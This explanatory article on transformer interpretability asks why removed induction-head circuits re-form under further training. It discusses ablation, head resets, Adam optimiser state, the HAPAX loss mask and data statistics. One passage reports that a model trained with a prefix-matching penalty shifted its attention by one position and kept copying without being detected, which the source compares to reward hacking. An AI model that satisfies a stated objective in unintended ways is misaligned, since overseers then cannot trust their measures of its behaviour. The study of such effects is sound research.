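# Why removed attention circuits re-form under further training in transformer models

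## Circuits, ways of removing them, and three explanations for their return

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Researchers can sometimes find a small set of components inside a trained transformer that together carry out a specific computation, such as copying a phrase from earlier in the text. They call such a set a circuit. To check that they have found the right components, they remove them and see whether the computation stops.

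When training continues after a circuit is removed, the computation often comes back, sometimes in the components that lost it and sometimes in others. There are three main explanations. The computation may still reduce prediction error on the training data. Other components may already be able to do part of it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower its prediction error, may also easily find the same solution again. Few published experiments remove a circuit and then resume training, so much of the evidence is indirect.

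### Heads, the residual stream and the induction circuit

A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

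where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. This running sum is the residual stream. The attention step moves information between positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can strike out one of them and leave the other terms of that layer as they were.

Several attention heads do the work of the attention step in parallel. Each has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, decide where the head reads: they produce a weight $A_{t,t'}$ for how much position $t$ attends to position $t'$, and for each $t$ these weights sum to one. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, decide what the head copies from there into the residual stream. At position $t$ the head adds

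$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

The best-studied circuit built from such heads continues a repeated sequence. Given A B … A, it predicts B, whatever tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes two heads in different layers that do this together. A previous-token head in the earlier layer marks each position with the identity of the token before it, so B's position is marked "preceded by A". At the second A, the query of the later head, called the induction head, matches this mark, so the head attends to B and copies it. This raises B's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability). Because the mark must exist before a later head can use it, induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

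In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), knocking out the eight or nine heads that passed a test for previous-token attention reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction task to zero in two open language models, from 4.05% in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% in OLMo 1B. Knocking out matched random heads did not lower accuracy in either model. A third model, OLMoE 1B-7B, fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but it also lost most of its accuracy when random heads were knocked out, so it is weaker evidence that the selected heads matter in particular. Accuracy was also low in all three models before any heads were knocked out.

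To find induction heads, researchers measure where each head looks on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. Random tokens give no clue to what comes next except the repetition itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, take $s$ random tokens $r_1 \ldots r_s$, follow them with $r_1 \ldots r_{s-1}$ again, and define the prefix-matching score of a head as

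$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

Each term is the attention from the second occurrence of $r_i$ to the token just after its first occurrence. Take $s = 4$ and the sequence K L M N K L M. The repeated tokens are at positions 5, 6 and 7, and an induction head should attend from them to positions 2 (L), 3 (M) and 4 (N). If a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention there, its score is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens up to and including the current one puts 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 there, so its score is about 0.17. This baseline is high only because the example is so short. It drops below 0.03 with $s = 25$, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a source sequence of 1,000 tokens for the same average.

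### Four interventions that count as removal

The word "removal" covers operations that leave a network in very different states.

The most common way to remove a circuit is ablation at test time. The experimenter runs the trained model and replaces a head's output with zeros, the head's average output, or its output on another input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that an average is preferable because zeros may push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers and found that, in small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced the benefit from earlier context. Test-time ablation doesn't change the weights, so any compensation happens within the same forward pass, without training. The heads that compensate are called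 backup heads.

In a reset, the experimenter overwrites a head's weight matrices once during training, using new random values or zeros, and then continues training as before with all weights trainable.

A mask held in place during training suppresses the head's output in every forward pass, so the rest of the network has to learn without that head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) built a framework for such experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. It holds chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, by analogy with optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to switch particular brain cells on and off.

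Finally, fine-tuning on altered data can damage a circuit without the experimenter targeting specific heads. The experimenter trains the finished model further on text for which the circuit's computation gives wrong answers, and gradient descent moves the weights away from that computation. The heads keep most of their structure, and how far their weights shift depends on the length and strength of the fine-tuning.

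### Where the gradient can flow afterwards

Whether a head can recover its old computation depends first on whether training can still change it. Write $z_t = \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'} W_V h_{t'}$ for what the head has gathered at position $t$, and let its contribution be $m\,W_O z_t$, where $m$ is 1 normally and 0 under a mask. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that contribution. The chain rule gives

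$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O} = m\sum_t g_t z_t^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = m\sum_{t,t'} A_{t,t'}\,W_O^\top g_t\, h_{t'}^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{t,t'}} = m\, g_t^\top W_O W_V h_{t'}$$

The query and key matrices receive their gradient through the last of these expressions. Every expression contains $m$, so a mask blocks the gradient to all four matrices. Without a mask, the gradient of $W_O$ depends on $W_V$, the gradient of $W_V$ depends on $W_O$, and the gradients of the query and key matrices depend on both.

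| Removal | Gradient to the head | Where the computation can return |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation at test time | None, as no training follows | Nowhere; compensation without training only |
| All four matrices reset to random values | Reaches all four at once | In place or elsewhere |
| $W_O$ set to zero once | Reaches $W_O$ at the first step, the other three after $W_O$ has moved | In place or elsewhere |
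| $W_O$ and $W_V$ both set to zero once | Reaches none | Elsewhere only |
| Mask on the output throughout training | Reaches none | Elsewhere only |
| Fine-tuning on altered data | Reaches all four | In place or elsewhere |

Masking a head and zeroing its output matrix produce exactly the same predictions at the moment of removal, but their effects differ greatly under further training. With $W_O$ at zero and the rest intact, an induction head still attends to the right token and computes that token's value, but no longer writes it out. The gradient on $W_O$ multiplies the error signal by that value, so the first update already points towards restoring the copy. A head reset to random values receives gradients in all its weights but has to learn both where to attend and what to write.

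Direct tests of these rules on attention heads are hard to find, but the same algebra appears in work on network initialisation. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) analyses an MLP block whose output matrix starts at zero. That matrix gets a non-zero gradient at the first step, so the block is active after one update. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) adds new blocks to an already trained language model, with the attention output matrix and one MLP matrix set to zero. The blocks pass their input through unchanged until training makes these matrices non-zero. Zeroing the scale of the normalisation layers instead left that scale with zero gradient.

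The closest parallel to zeroing both $W_O$ and $W_V$ comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and adds a trained product of two thin matrices, $BA$. According to *Stable-LoRA* (2026), starting both matrices at zero puts them on a saddle point where the gradient vanishes and training halts. If only $B$ starts at zero, $A$ gets no gradient until $B$ has moved. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) links this to much slower convergence than in ordinary fine-tuning, particularly at small learning rates. A head with only $W_O$ zeroed might also start slowly for this reason, but it has an advantage over LoRA because its value matrix is already trained, while $A$ usually starts from random numbers.

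Some practical details can change the results in the table. If the value computation includes a bias term, as in GPT-2, zeroing $W_V$ and $W_O$ still leaves $z_t$ non-zero and $W_O$ can start to change, so the experimenter must also zero the bias. Masking only the attention pattern stops the query and key matrices from learning, but $W_V$ and $W_O$ can still learn. A full mask leaves the head's weights in place. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, may shrink them, but if the experimenter lifts the mask soon enough, the old head will still be there, and its return would not be evidence of re-formation.

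### What counts as a return

A circuit's behaviour, attention pattern and causal role may not all return together. The behaviour has returned when the model again completes repeated random sequences. The attention pattern has returned when some head again has a high prefix-matching score. The causal role has returned when the behaviour again depends on that head, and testing this requires a new ablation.

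Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction heads by adding the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the training loss as a penalty. When they computed the penalty on separate synthetic sequences, the models kept the pattern on natural text. Computing it on the training text itself did lower the score, but the models still learned to copy random sequences. Their heads read the information from positions one place off the usual one, so induction continued in a form that the score did not detect.

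The opposite mismatch appeared in a model that they trained with the loss switched off for tokens that copying would have predicted correctly. They took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and ablated each at the last token. Six of the ten suppressed the correct token despite attending to the right place, compared with two of ten in an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues point out that even a successful ablation shows only that a head is necessary at the checkpoint tested.

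### Three explanations and what they predict

The first explanation is that circuits return because of the task statistics, meaning the properties of the training data that make a computation lower the loss. A reset leaves the data unchanged, so every repeated pair of words in the next batch produces a higher loss than it did before, and the gradient again strengthens whatever would predict the second word. If this explanation is right, the circuit should return as long as the data contain enough repetition, and should not return if the repetition is removed or stops counting towards the loss. It should also return faster where repeats are common, because more of each batch then pushes the weights in the same direction. The explanation gives little basis for predicting which heads will form the circuit. The best evidence for it comes from work on how such circuits first form. In synthetic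 experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2022, summarised by Barez and colleagues, transformers learned to use their context only when items came in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes. When the same content was spread out uniformly, they stored the answers in their weights.

The second explanation is redundancy across heads. If several heads can already do part of the circuit's work, removing the strongest leaves a partial version that training only has to strengthen. This predicts that the circuit will return quickly, in other heads whose scores were above the floor before the removal. It also predicts that the behaviour will be only partly lost immediately after the removal, and that removing those other heads too will slow or stop the return.

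There is good evidence that such spare capacity exists. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads of each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from seeing a random block of tokens a second time. Ablating a larger group in which induction heads were concentrated destroyed more of the gain, though the group was so large that it was barely a circuit. In Pythia-2.8B it held 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it destroyed 97.1% of the gain, against 2.9% for an equally large set drawn from the remaining heads. Kadem and Zheng explain why single ablations can mislead. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect and makes both look unimportant, while removing both has a large effect. Still, spare capacity in a fixed model does not show that further training would use it, and testing that requires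 resuming the training.

The third explanation concerns optimisation dynamics, the path that gradient descent takes through the possible settings of the weights. An induction circuit is hard to find the first time because each half is of little use without the other. A previous-token mark helps induction only if a later head reads it, and a head that reads marks has no use until they exist. Removing the induction heads leaves the marks in place, so this explanation predicts that the circuit will form in fewer steps the second time. It also predicts that the gradient will determine where the circuit re-forms, with a head that kept some useful matrices recovering in place, and that details of the training procedure such as the learning rate will matter.

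An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports the idea that having one half of the circuit ready-made speeds up the formation of the other. They changed the architecture so that previous-token information was available within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. Barez and colleagues connect this kind of delay followed by sudden progress with a theory in which gradient descent slows down near one saddle point after another, though they caution that the link to realistic transformers is not fully established. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on the speed of recovery. Adding layers to a model partway through training temporarily disrupted prefix matching, which recovered quickly with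 further training. But adding layers removes nothing, and most of the strongest final induction heads descended from copies of earlier ones.

Where a circuit forms may depend partly on chance. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer that held previous-token heads, from a model at step 5,000, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is a small effect, since mature induction heads score 0.8 or above, but the heads that responded most were among the five strongest at the end of ordinary training. Initial random weights seem to predispose some heads to become induction heads, so resetting heads to new random values could change which ones are favoured.

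The three explanations are compatible. Suppose someone resets the induction heads of a half-trained model. The training data create pressure for the circuit to return, because the loss on repeated phrases is now higher. Heads in neighbouring layers that already match prefixes weakly are places where it can re-form. Training can also rebuild it quickly, because the information induction heads need is still present at every position. Removing any one of these factors might slow or prevent the return, so experiments could separate them by changing the data without altering the heads, measuring every head's prefix-matching score before and after the reset, or comparing how long the circuit takes to form the first and second times.

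Some outcomes are still ambiguous. A quick return in other heads fits both redundancy and easy optimisation, and experimenters can distinguish the two only if they have scores from before the removal, to check whether those heads already performed some of the circuit's function. The circuit may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the removal. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) removed no circuits, yet of all the heads in the induction circuit either when it first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both points. Experimenters who find a circuit in new heads after a reset therefore need a second run of the same model, without the reset, to measure how far the circuit would have moved anyway.

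## Induction heads reset during pretraining

The most direct experiment on re-formation took place during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper discussed above, describes it in an appendix. The researchers wanted to train a language model that could not copy from its context, to see which other abilities would still develop. One of their first ideas was to reset induction heads as soon as they appeared, but the heads came back, and they listed the method among the variants they had found ineffective. They designed the experiment to suppress copying, not to find out why the heads return.

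### Resetting every head above a threshold

The reset run used a model with 160 million parameters, compared with 1 billion in the paper's main models. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, that head was reinitialized and training continued on the same data. The paper reports that the model formed three times more induction heads than it would have in an ordinary run, counting heads with a score above 0.25 because the resets kept removing those above 0.3. The plots cover about 4,500 training steps.

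The count shows that the attention pattern returned, but not whether the behaviour or the causal role did. The appendix gives no copying accuracy for this run and no ablation of the new heads. It also omits how often the scores were checked. It doesn't identify which heads passed 0.25, so the computation may have returned in the same heads, in others or in both.

The appendix also does not give the number of random seeds, so some of the difference could be chance. Judging by the main models, though, chance alone is unlikely to produce a threefold gap. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point. Two more runs, with different seeds and hardware, had 8 and 9 such heads.

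A model with more induction heads does not necessarily copy more. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and a head that puts 0.28 of its attention on the right token adds roughly 0.28 of the copied value. Suppose an ordinary model has 6 induction heads that each put 0.8 of their attention on the right token, while a reset model has 18 that each put 0.28 there. These fractions sum to 4.8 in the ordinary model and 5.0 in the reset model, so if all the heads write equally strongly, both models copy about equally well.

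*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate copying component to language models with 1.7 billion parameters and counts every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. On random sequences of length 128, the main body of these models had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the models with the extra component copied better. This is also indirect evidence for the first explanation, which is based on the training data. When another component already copies, less prediction error remains for induction heads to reduce, so fewer of them form.

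The reset rule could itself have produced many weak heads. Suppose two heads pass the 0.3 threshold and are reset. The loss on repeated phrases rises, and the gradient strengthens every other head that already matches prefixes a little. Heads that grow past 0.3 are reset at the next check, while a head at 0.28 keeps its weights. No term in the loss holds heads below 0.3, but only heads that happen to stay there avoid a reset. After many rounds, the model could have many heads just under the threshold.

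The count would also be higher if heads grow back quickly after each reset, because many may be partly regrown at any given moment, and long gaps between checks would let more of them pass 0.25. Plots of individual heads could distinguish the two cases, because a surviving weak head would give a nearly flat line below 0.3, while a head that keeps growing back would give a saw-tooth.

Part of the gap may also come from the ordinary run. In the 1-billion-parameter model, many heads suddenly reached a high score early in training and then declined. If the smaller model behaved the same way, some of its induction heads may have fallen below 0.25 while the reset model was still forming new ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a measure without a fixed threshold, the average score of whichever heads rank in the top 2% at each checkpoint. The same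 measure would show whether the strongest heads in the reset run weakened as the number of induction heads grew.

### Why the heads came back

The reset left the training data unchanged, so copying still lowered the loss. Şahin and colleagues calculated that copying could have predicted 31.7% of the tokens in their main models' training text. If the smaller model's training text was similar, losing its induction heads would have raised the error on a large share of each batch. They also conclude that a model tends to arrive at similar solutions for copying when the data stay the same. The result is what one would expect if the data drive the heads' return. But they did not test resets with data on which copying didn't lower the loss, so the experiment can't show that the heads would have stayed away in that case.

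Redundancy could also have contributed to re-formation. The rule never reset heads below the 0.3 threshold, so the model kept any partial induction heads after every reset. A lower threshold, such as 0.1, would remove most of them. If re-formation then slowed, that would be evidence that the partial heads had sped it up. The paper reports results only for the 0.3 threshold.

The third explanation, that gradient descent easily finds the circuit again, also fits. The prefix-matching score doesn't detect previous-token heads, so the rule should not have reset them, and a newly reset head could immediately use the information they write about preceding tokens. This probably helps only a little, since the untrained heads in the test described above scored no more than 0.122 with such information available. Most of the rise to 0.3 would have to come from training.

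It is also unclear how much of a circuit the resets removed. If the rule applied from the start of training, as the paper's description suggests, most heads were reset soon after their scores first passed 0.3, well below the score of a mature induction head. The experiment would then be closer to repeatedly interrupting a circuit's first formation than to removing a finished circuit. The appendix doesn't compare how long heads took to form before and after a reset, although the third explanation makes its clearest prediction about that comparison.

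### Resetting the optimiser's state as well

A second protocol reset the optimiser's stored state along with the weights of each head above 0.3. An optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, usually stores information about past gradients for every weight. The first protocol left this information in place when a head received new weights.

This time training got stuck, and the prefix-matching score rose in every head. As evidence, the appendix plots the scores just before each reset, which is why some exceed 0.3. It also cites a second plot for the stall, but that plot's caption describes the ordinary model. The appendix includes no loss curve, so readers can't tell when the stall began or how complete it was.

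The rise in every head suggests that training on the data still favoured copying throughout the model, while the resets prevented any one head from doing most of it. The two protocols differ only in the optimiser's state, so that state probably affects how a circuit re-forms, unless the two runs differed by chance. The first version of the paper included a guess about the momentum of Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, but the latest version omits it.

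### The first updates after Adam's averages are zero

The effect of such a reset can be calculated from Adam's formula. The calculation below is arithmetic, not a finding of the paper, and it only suggests a possible cause of the stall. It uses the settings of the open Pythia models, as the paper's main runs did, and assumes that the smaller model used them too.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

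$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Pythia uses $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. The terms $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. After a thousand steps they are practically 1 and no longer correct anything.

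Now set $m$ and $v$ to zero late in training. At the next step, $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.05g^2$, so the size of the update is

$$|\Delta w| \approx \eta\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.05\,g^2}} \approx 0.447\,\eta$$

The size of the gradient cancels out, so every weight in the head moves by the same distance, in a direction determined by a single batch.

Normally the step size depends on how consistent the gradients are. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, Adam moves the weight by $\eta$ each time. If its gradients are random and average to zero, they largely cancel in $m$ and a typical step is only $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}\,\eta \approx 0.23\,\eta$. Clearing both averages therefore halves the first step for a weight with a steady gradient and doubles it for a weight whose gradient is only noise. The table gives typical step sizes as multiples of $\eta$.

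| Steps since clearing | Steady gradient | Random gradient | Random gradient, step count also restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Long after | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The last column applies if the reset also sets the step count $t$ back to zero, which makes the correction terms matter again. A weight with a steady gradient then moves by $\eta$ at every step, but random gradients cause much larger steps at first than later. Software usually keeps one step count per weight matrix, and one matrix often holds the weights of several heads. In that case, clearing one head's share of the optimizer state would not reset the count.

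When the optimiser's state is kept, as in the first protocol, the new gradients have much less effect on a reset head at first. Suppose they are a tenth as large as the old head's. Because $v$ still reflects the old gradients, the first new gradient moves a weight by only about $0.01\,\eta$, some 44 times less than after clearing. The old average $m$ also keeps pushing each weight in the direction it was moving before the reset. If the old gradients had been steady, this push could add up to about $12\,\eta$. At Pythia's peak learning rate for a model of this size, $6 \times 10^{-4}$, that is about 0.007, or roughly a third of a typical initial weight of 0.02. The push might help the head recover its old function, or it might be useless, because it suited the old weights and the new ones are random.

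Clearing Adam's averages once is unlikely to stall training. At the same learning rate, the first update after clearing is about $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, little more than 1% of a typical initial weight, and step sizes are close to normal within about 50 steps. The effect would have to build up over many resets. If heads kept passing 0.3 and their averages were cleared every few steps, most of their updates would be noisy. If heads were checked only every few hundred steps, this explanation would fail. Clearing Adam's averages for the same heads without changing their weights would test it more directly.

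### Penalising the attention pattern

The penalty on prefix matching, mentioned above, comes from the same appendix. Şahin and colleagues defined it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{pm} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{PM}(l,h)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is averaged over all heads, raising one head's score from 0 to 1 in a model with 128 heads adds only $0.008\lambda$ to the loss. The language-modelling part of the loss still rewards correct copying, so the model can lower its total loss by copying without producing the penalised pattern.

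When calculated on the training text, the penalty applied at positions where copying would have worked. The model avoided the penalty by shifting its attention one position, and it still learned to repeat random sequences at both penalty strengths for which copying accuracy is reported.

In the earlier sequence K L M N K, an ordinary induction head at the second K attends to position 2 and copies L. The shifted head attends to position 3, where the token is M. A previous-token head has already marked that position as "preceded by L", so the shifted head can copy L from the mark. To find position 3, it would need another mark showing that K occurred two places earlier. The paper shows the shifted attention but doesn't trace the rest of the circuit, so this is only one possible mechanism.

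The penalty acted during training and removed no existing circuit, so the result is only indirect evidence about re-formation. It supports the idea that the data drive copying, because the function survived when its usual form was penalized. It also shows a weakness in the reset experiment, which used the same score to decide which heads to reset. A head that copied from the shifted position would have had a low score and would not have been reset. The paper compares the model's workaround to reward hacking, in which a system meets a stated objective in an unintended way. This result led the researchers to stop suppressing the attention pattern and instead remove the reward for copying.

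## Withholding the training signal that rewards copying

If the training data cause induction heads to return, the heads should not form when copying no longer lowers the loss, even if nobody alters them directly. After giving up on resets, Şahin and colleagues built a training method that can test this, called HAPAX after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It changes only which predictions count towards the loss and leaves the text and the network as they are.

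### Which positions the loss skips

HAPAX skips a position if the token there and the token before it have already appeared as a pair earlier in the same context window. Take a short sentence in which every word is one token. Bold type marks the skipped positions:

the old dog saw the **old dog** run

The second "old" follows "the", as the first did, so a model could predict it by copying. The same goes for the second "dog". The second "the" is a repeated word, but it still counts because the pair "saw the" is new and an induction head has nothing to match. "Run" also counts because "dog run" is new.

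For a sequence $x_1 \ldots x_T$, the set of skipped positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

Let $k_t$ be 0 if position $t$ is in this set and 1 if it is not. The HAPAX loss averages the prediction error over the positions that remain:

$$\frac{\sum_t k_t\,\big(-\ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_t k_t}$$

Skipping a token removes only the gradient for predicting it. The token stays in the input, so the model can still attend to it when predicting later tokens.

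### Copying without the reward

Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the Pile, a large public collection of text, one with the ordinary loss and one with HAPAX. Training lasted 19,900 steps and covered 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX skipped 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. To measure copying, they gave each model 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the model predicted the last one. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

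The HAPAX model also had fewer and weaker induction heads. Only one of its heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, against 12 in the ordinary model. With two other random seeds, HAPAX produced 1 and 2 such heads, again far fewer than training with the ordinary loss. Prefix matching appeared suddenly in the ordinary model but developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps, in the HAPAX model. Copying was also much weaker under HAPAX in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

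A model that learns from a third fewer tokens might copy badly because it has had less training. To rule this out, the researchers trained a third model, skipping the same number of positions in each context but choosing them at random. The table gives the results at step 5,000.

| Positions that the loss skips | Accuracy on random repetition | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
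| 31.7%, chosen at random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| 31.7%, chosen by HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random skipping had almost no effect on copying, so the choice of positions must explain the drop. The control ended at step 5,000 because computing power was limited, so it can't show whether the gap would have stayed as large until step 19,900.

The validation losses also give a rough idea of how much copying helps predict ordinary text. The HAPAX model's loss was 1.09 higher than the ordinary model's. If the whole difference came from the 31.7% of tokens that copying can predict, the loss on those tokens was about 3.4 higher, so the HAPAX model typically gave them about a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model did. A model that loses all its induction heads would also have a higher loss on every batch of ordinary text, but the increase would probably be smaller, because HAPAX does more than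 remove the reward for copying.

### The loss also penalises copying

Copying gives the wrong answer at every position that HAPAX still counts toward the loss. A position counts only if its pair is new, so a token that followed the preceding token earlier in the text can't be the right prediction. After the second "dog" in the example, an induction head would raise the probability of "saw", but the next word is "run". The model can lower its loss by making earlier continuations less likely, so HAPAX not only removes the reward for copying but also trains the model against it.

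Two results fit this reading. The HAPAX model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, which Şahin and colleagues attribute to a growing incentive not to repeat. Six of the model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads also suppressed the token they attended to. A head has to find a token before it can suppress it, so the penalty may be one reason prefix matching survived.

Another reason the researchers suggest is that previous-token heads have uses besides copying, such as joining pieces of words into whole words, and later heads may use the information they produce. Initial weights seem to matter too. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the finished HAPAX model were among those that had responded when the researchers supplied previous-token information to an untrained network with the same random starting weights.

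Some of the reward for copying also remained. HAPAX excludes only exact repeats from the loss, but "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with very similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). Their cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. If a phrase recurs with such a small difference, its tokens still count towards the loss, and a head that matches them approximately still lowers it.

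A stricter version of the mask also skips near repeats. It treats two token pairs as the same if their first tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.3 and their second tokens do too. This raised the share of skipped tokens to 52.5%, and accuracy on random repetition ended 89% below the ordinary model's. The further drop suggests that near repeats had sustained some copying, but the stricter mask also removed a lot of training signal unrelated to copying. Şahin and colleagues did not train a model with 52.5% of positions skipped at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from each change.

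The effect of the exact mask also weakened during training. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's accuracy on random repetition was about a seventh of the ordinary model's, and by the end of training it was about a third. Its ability to copy random tokens therefore improved relative to the ordinary model's, even though the loss never rewarded an exact repeat. If someone reset induction heads and then trained with this mask, a slow, partial return of the heads would not by itself count against the explanation based on the data.

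### Varying the reward from zero to four times

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) varied the reward for copying in steps, using a tiny model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They chose tokens by their effect on the heads of a model that had already formed an induction circuit, rather than by looking for repeated pairs in the text.

For each head $C$ and each token $y$ in its context $x$, they estimated a quantity called susceptibility:

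$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

The covariance is over many small random variations of the trained weights. $L$ is the average loss, $\phi_C$ is the change in $L$ when only head $C$ varies, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token in question. The result estimates how giving that token slightly more weight in the training data would change the head's contribution to the loss.

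With 16 heads, every token gets 16 such numbers. The researchers reduced them to a few main directions of variation using principal component analysis. On the second of these directions, tokens that continue a repeated pair had strongly negative values. If $p$ is a token's value on this direction, its weight in the new training loss was

$$w(p) = \begin{cases} a & p \le -2 \\ 1 + (1-a)\,p/2 & -2 < p < 0 \\ 1 & p \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

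with $a$ set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. A token with $p = -1$, for example, had half its usual weight when $a = 0$ and two and a half times its usual weight when $a = 4$. Wang and Murfet trained four models for each setting, for up to about 20,000 steps.

When the training signal that rewards copying had a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed, though the paper concludes more strongly that the circuit did not form at all. At the usual weight, the models typically had one induction head and sometimes two. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made induction heads appear earlier and reach higher prefix-matching scores, and at four times the usual weight the models often had three.

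This gradual response is useful because HAPAX compares only two conditions. It also makes the cause of the threefold increase after resets, described in the previous section, less clear. Extra reward for copying can increase the number of heads, and a reset temporarily raises the loss on repeated text, so the threshold rule may not explain the whole increase.

This method of choosing tokens is less precise than an exact match. Wang and Murfet explain that the second direction reflects a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, with repeated pairs at one end and word endings at the other. Setting the chosen tokens' weight to zero also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. The experiment had no control that gave zero weight to an equal number of random tokens, but the random mask in the larger HAPAX experiment makes it less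 likely that the loss of training signal alone explains the result.

Previous-token heads followed much the same pattern as induction heads, which affects how easily gradient descent could rebuild a circuit from the previous-token information they write. In this small model, previous-token heads seem to have developed largely because the induction circuit depends on them. If the reward for copying disappeared along with the induction heads, the previous-token heads might slowly change too, and the induction heads would then take longer to re-form. In larger models, previous-token heads have other uses that may keep them in place.

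### How much repetition is enough

Real text almost always contains some repetition, so it helps to know how much is needed for induction heads to form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) kept the ordinary loss and changed the data. Most of their models were small, with 50 million parameters and two layers.

The researchers separated two properties of repeated pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by B. Reliability is the share of those repeats in which B follows again. They generated text from natural word-pair statistics with both properties set to chosen values, then trained 60 models on different combinations.

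Induction heads failed to form when opportunities to copy were too rare or copying was too often wrong, and reliability mattered more. Heads formed when 10% of tokens gave an opportunity to copy and copying was right 30% of the time, but not when 30% of tokens gave an opportunity and copying was right only 10% of the time. Completed repeats made up 3% of all tokens in both texts, but a head that copies at every opportunity in the second text is wrong nine times out of ten.

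Aoyama and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model. The curve gives a boundary for the reliability $P_B$ that induction heads need at a given frequency $P_A$:

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

At this boundary, the predicted top score is 0.5. Copying has to be right about 89% of the time when 1% of tokens give an opportunity to copy, about 37% when 10% do, and about 16% when 90% do. The researchers used contexts of only 64 tokens here, so these values may not hold for models that read much longer texts.

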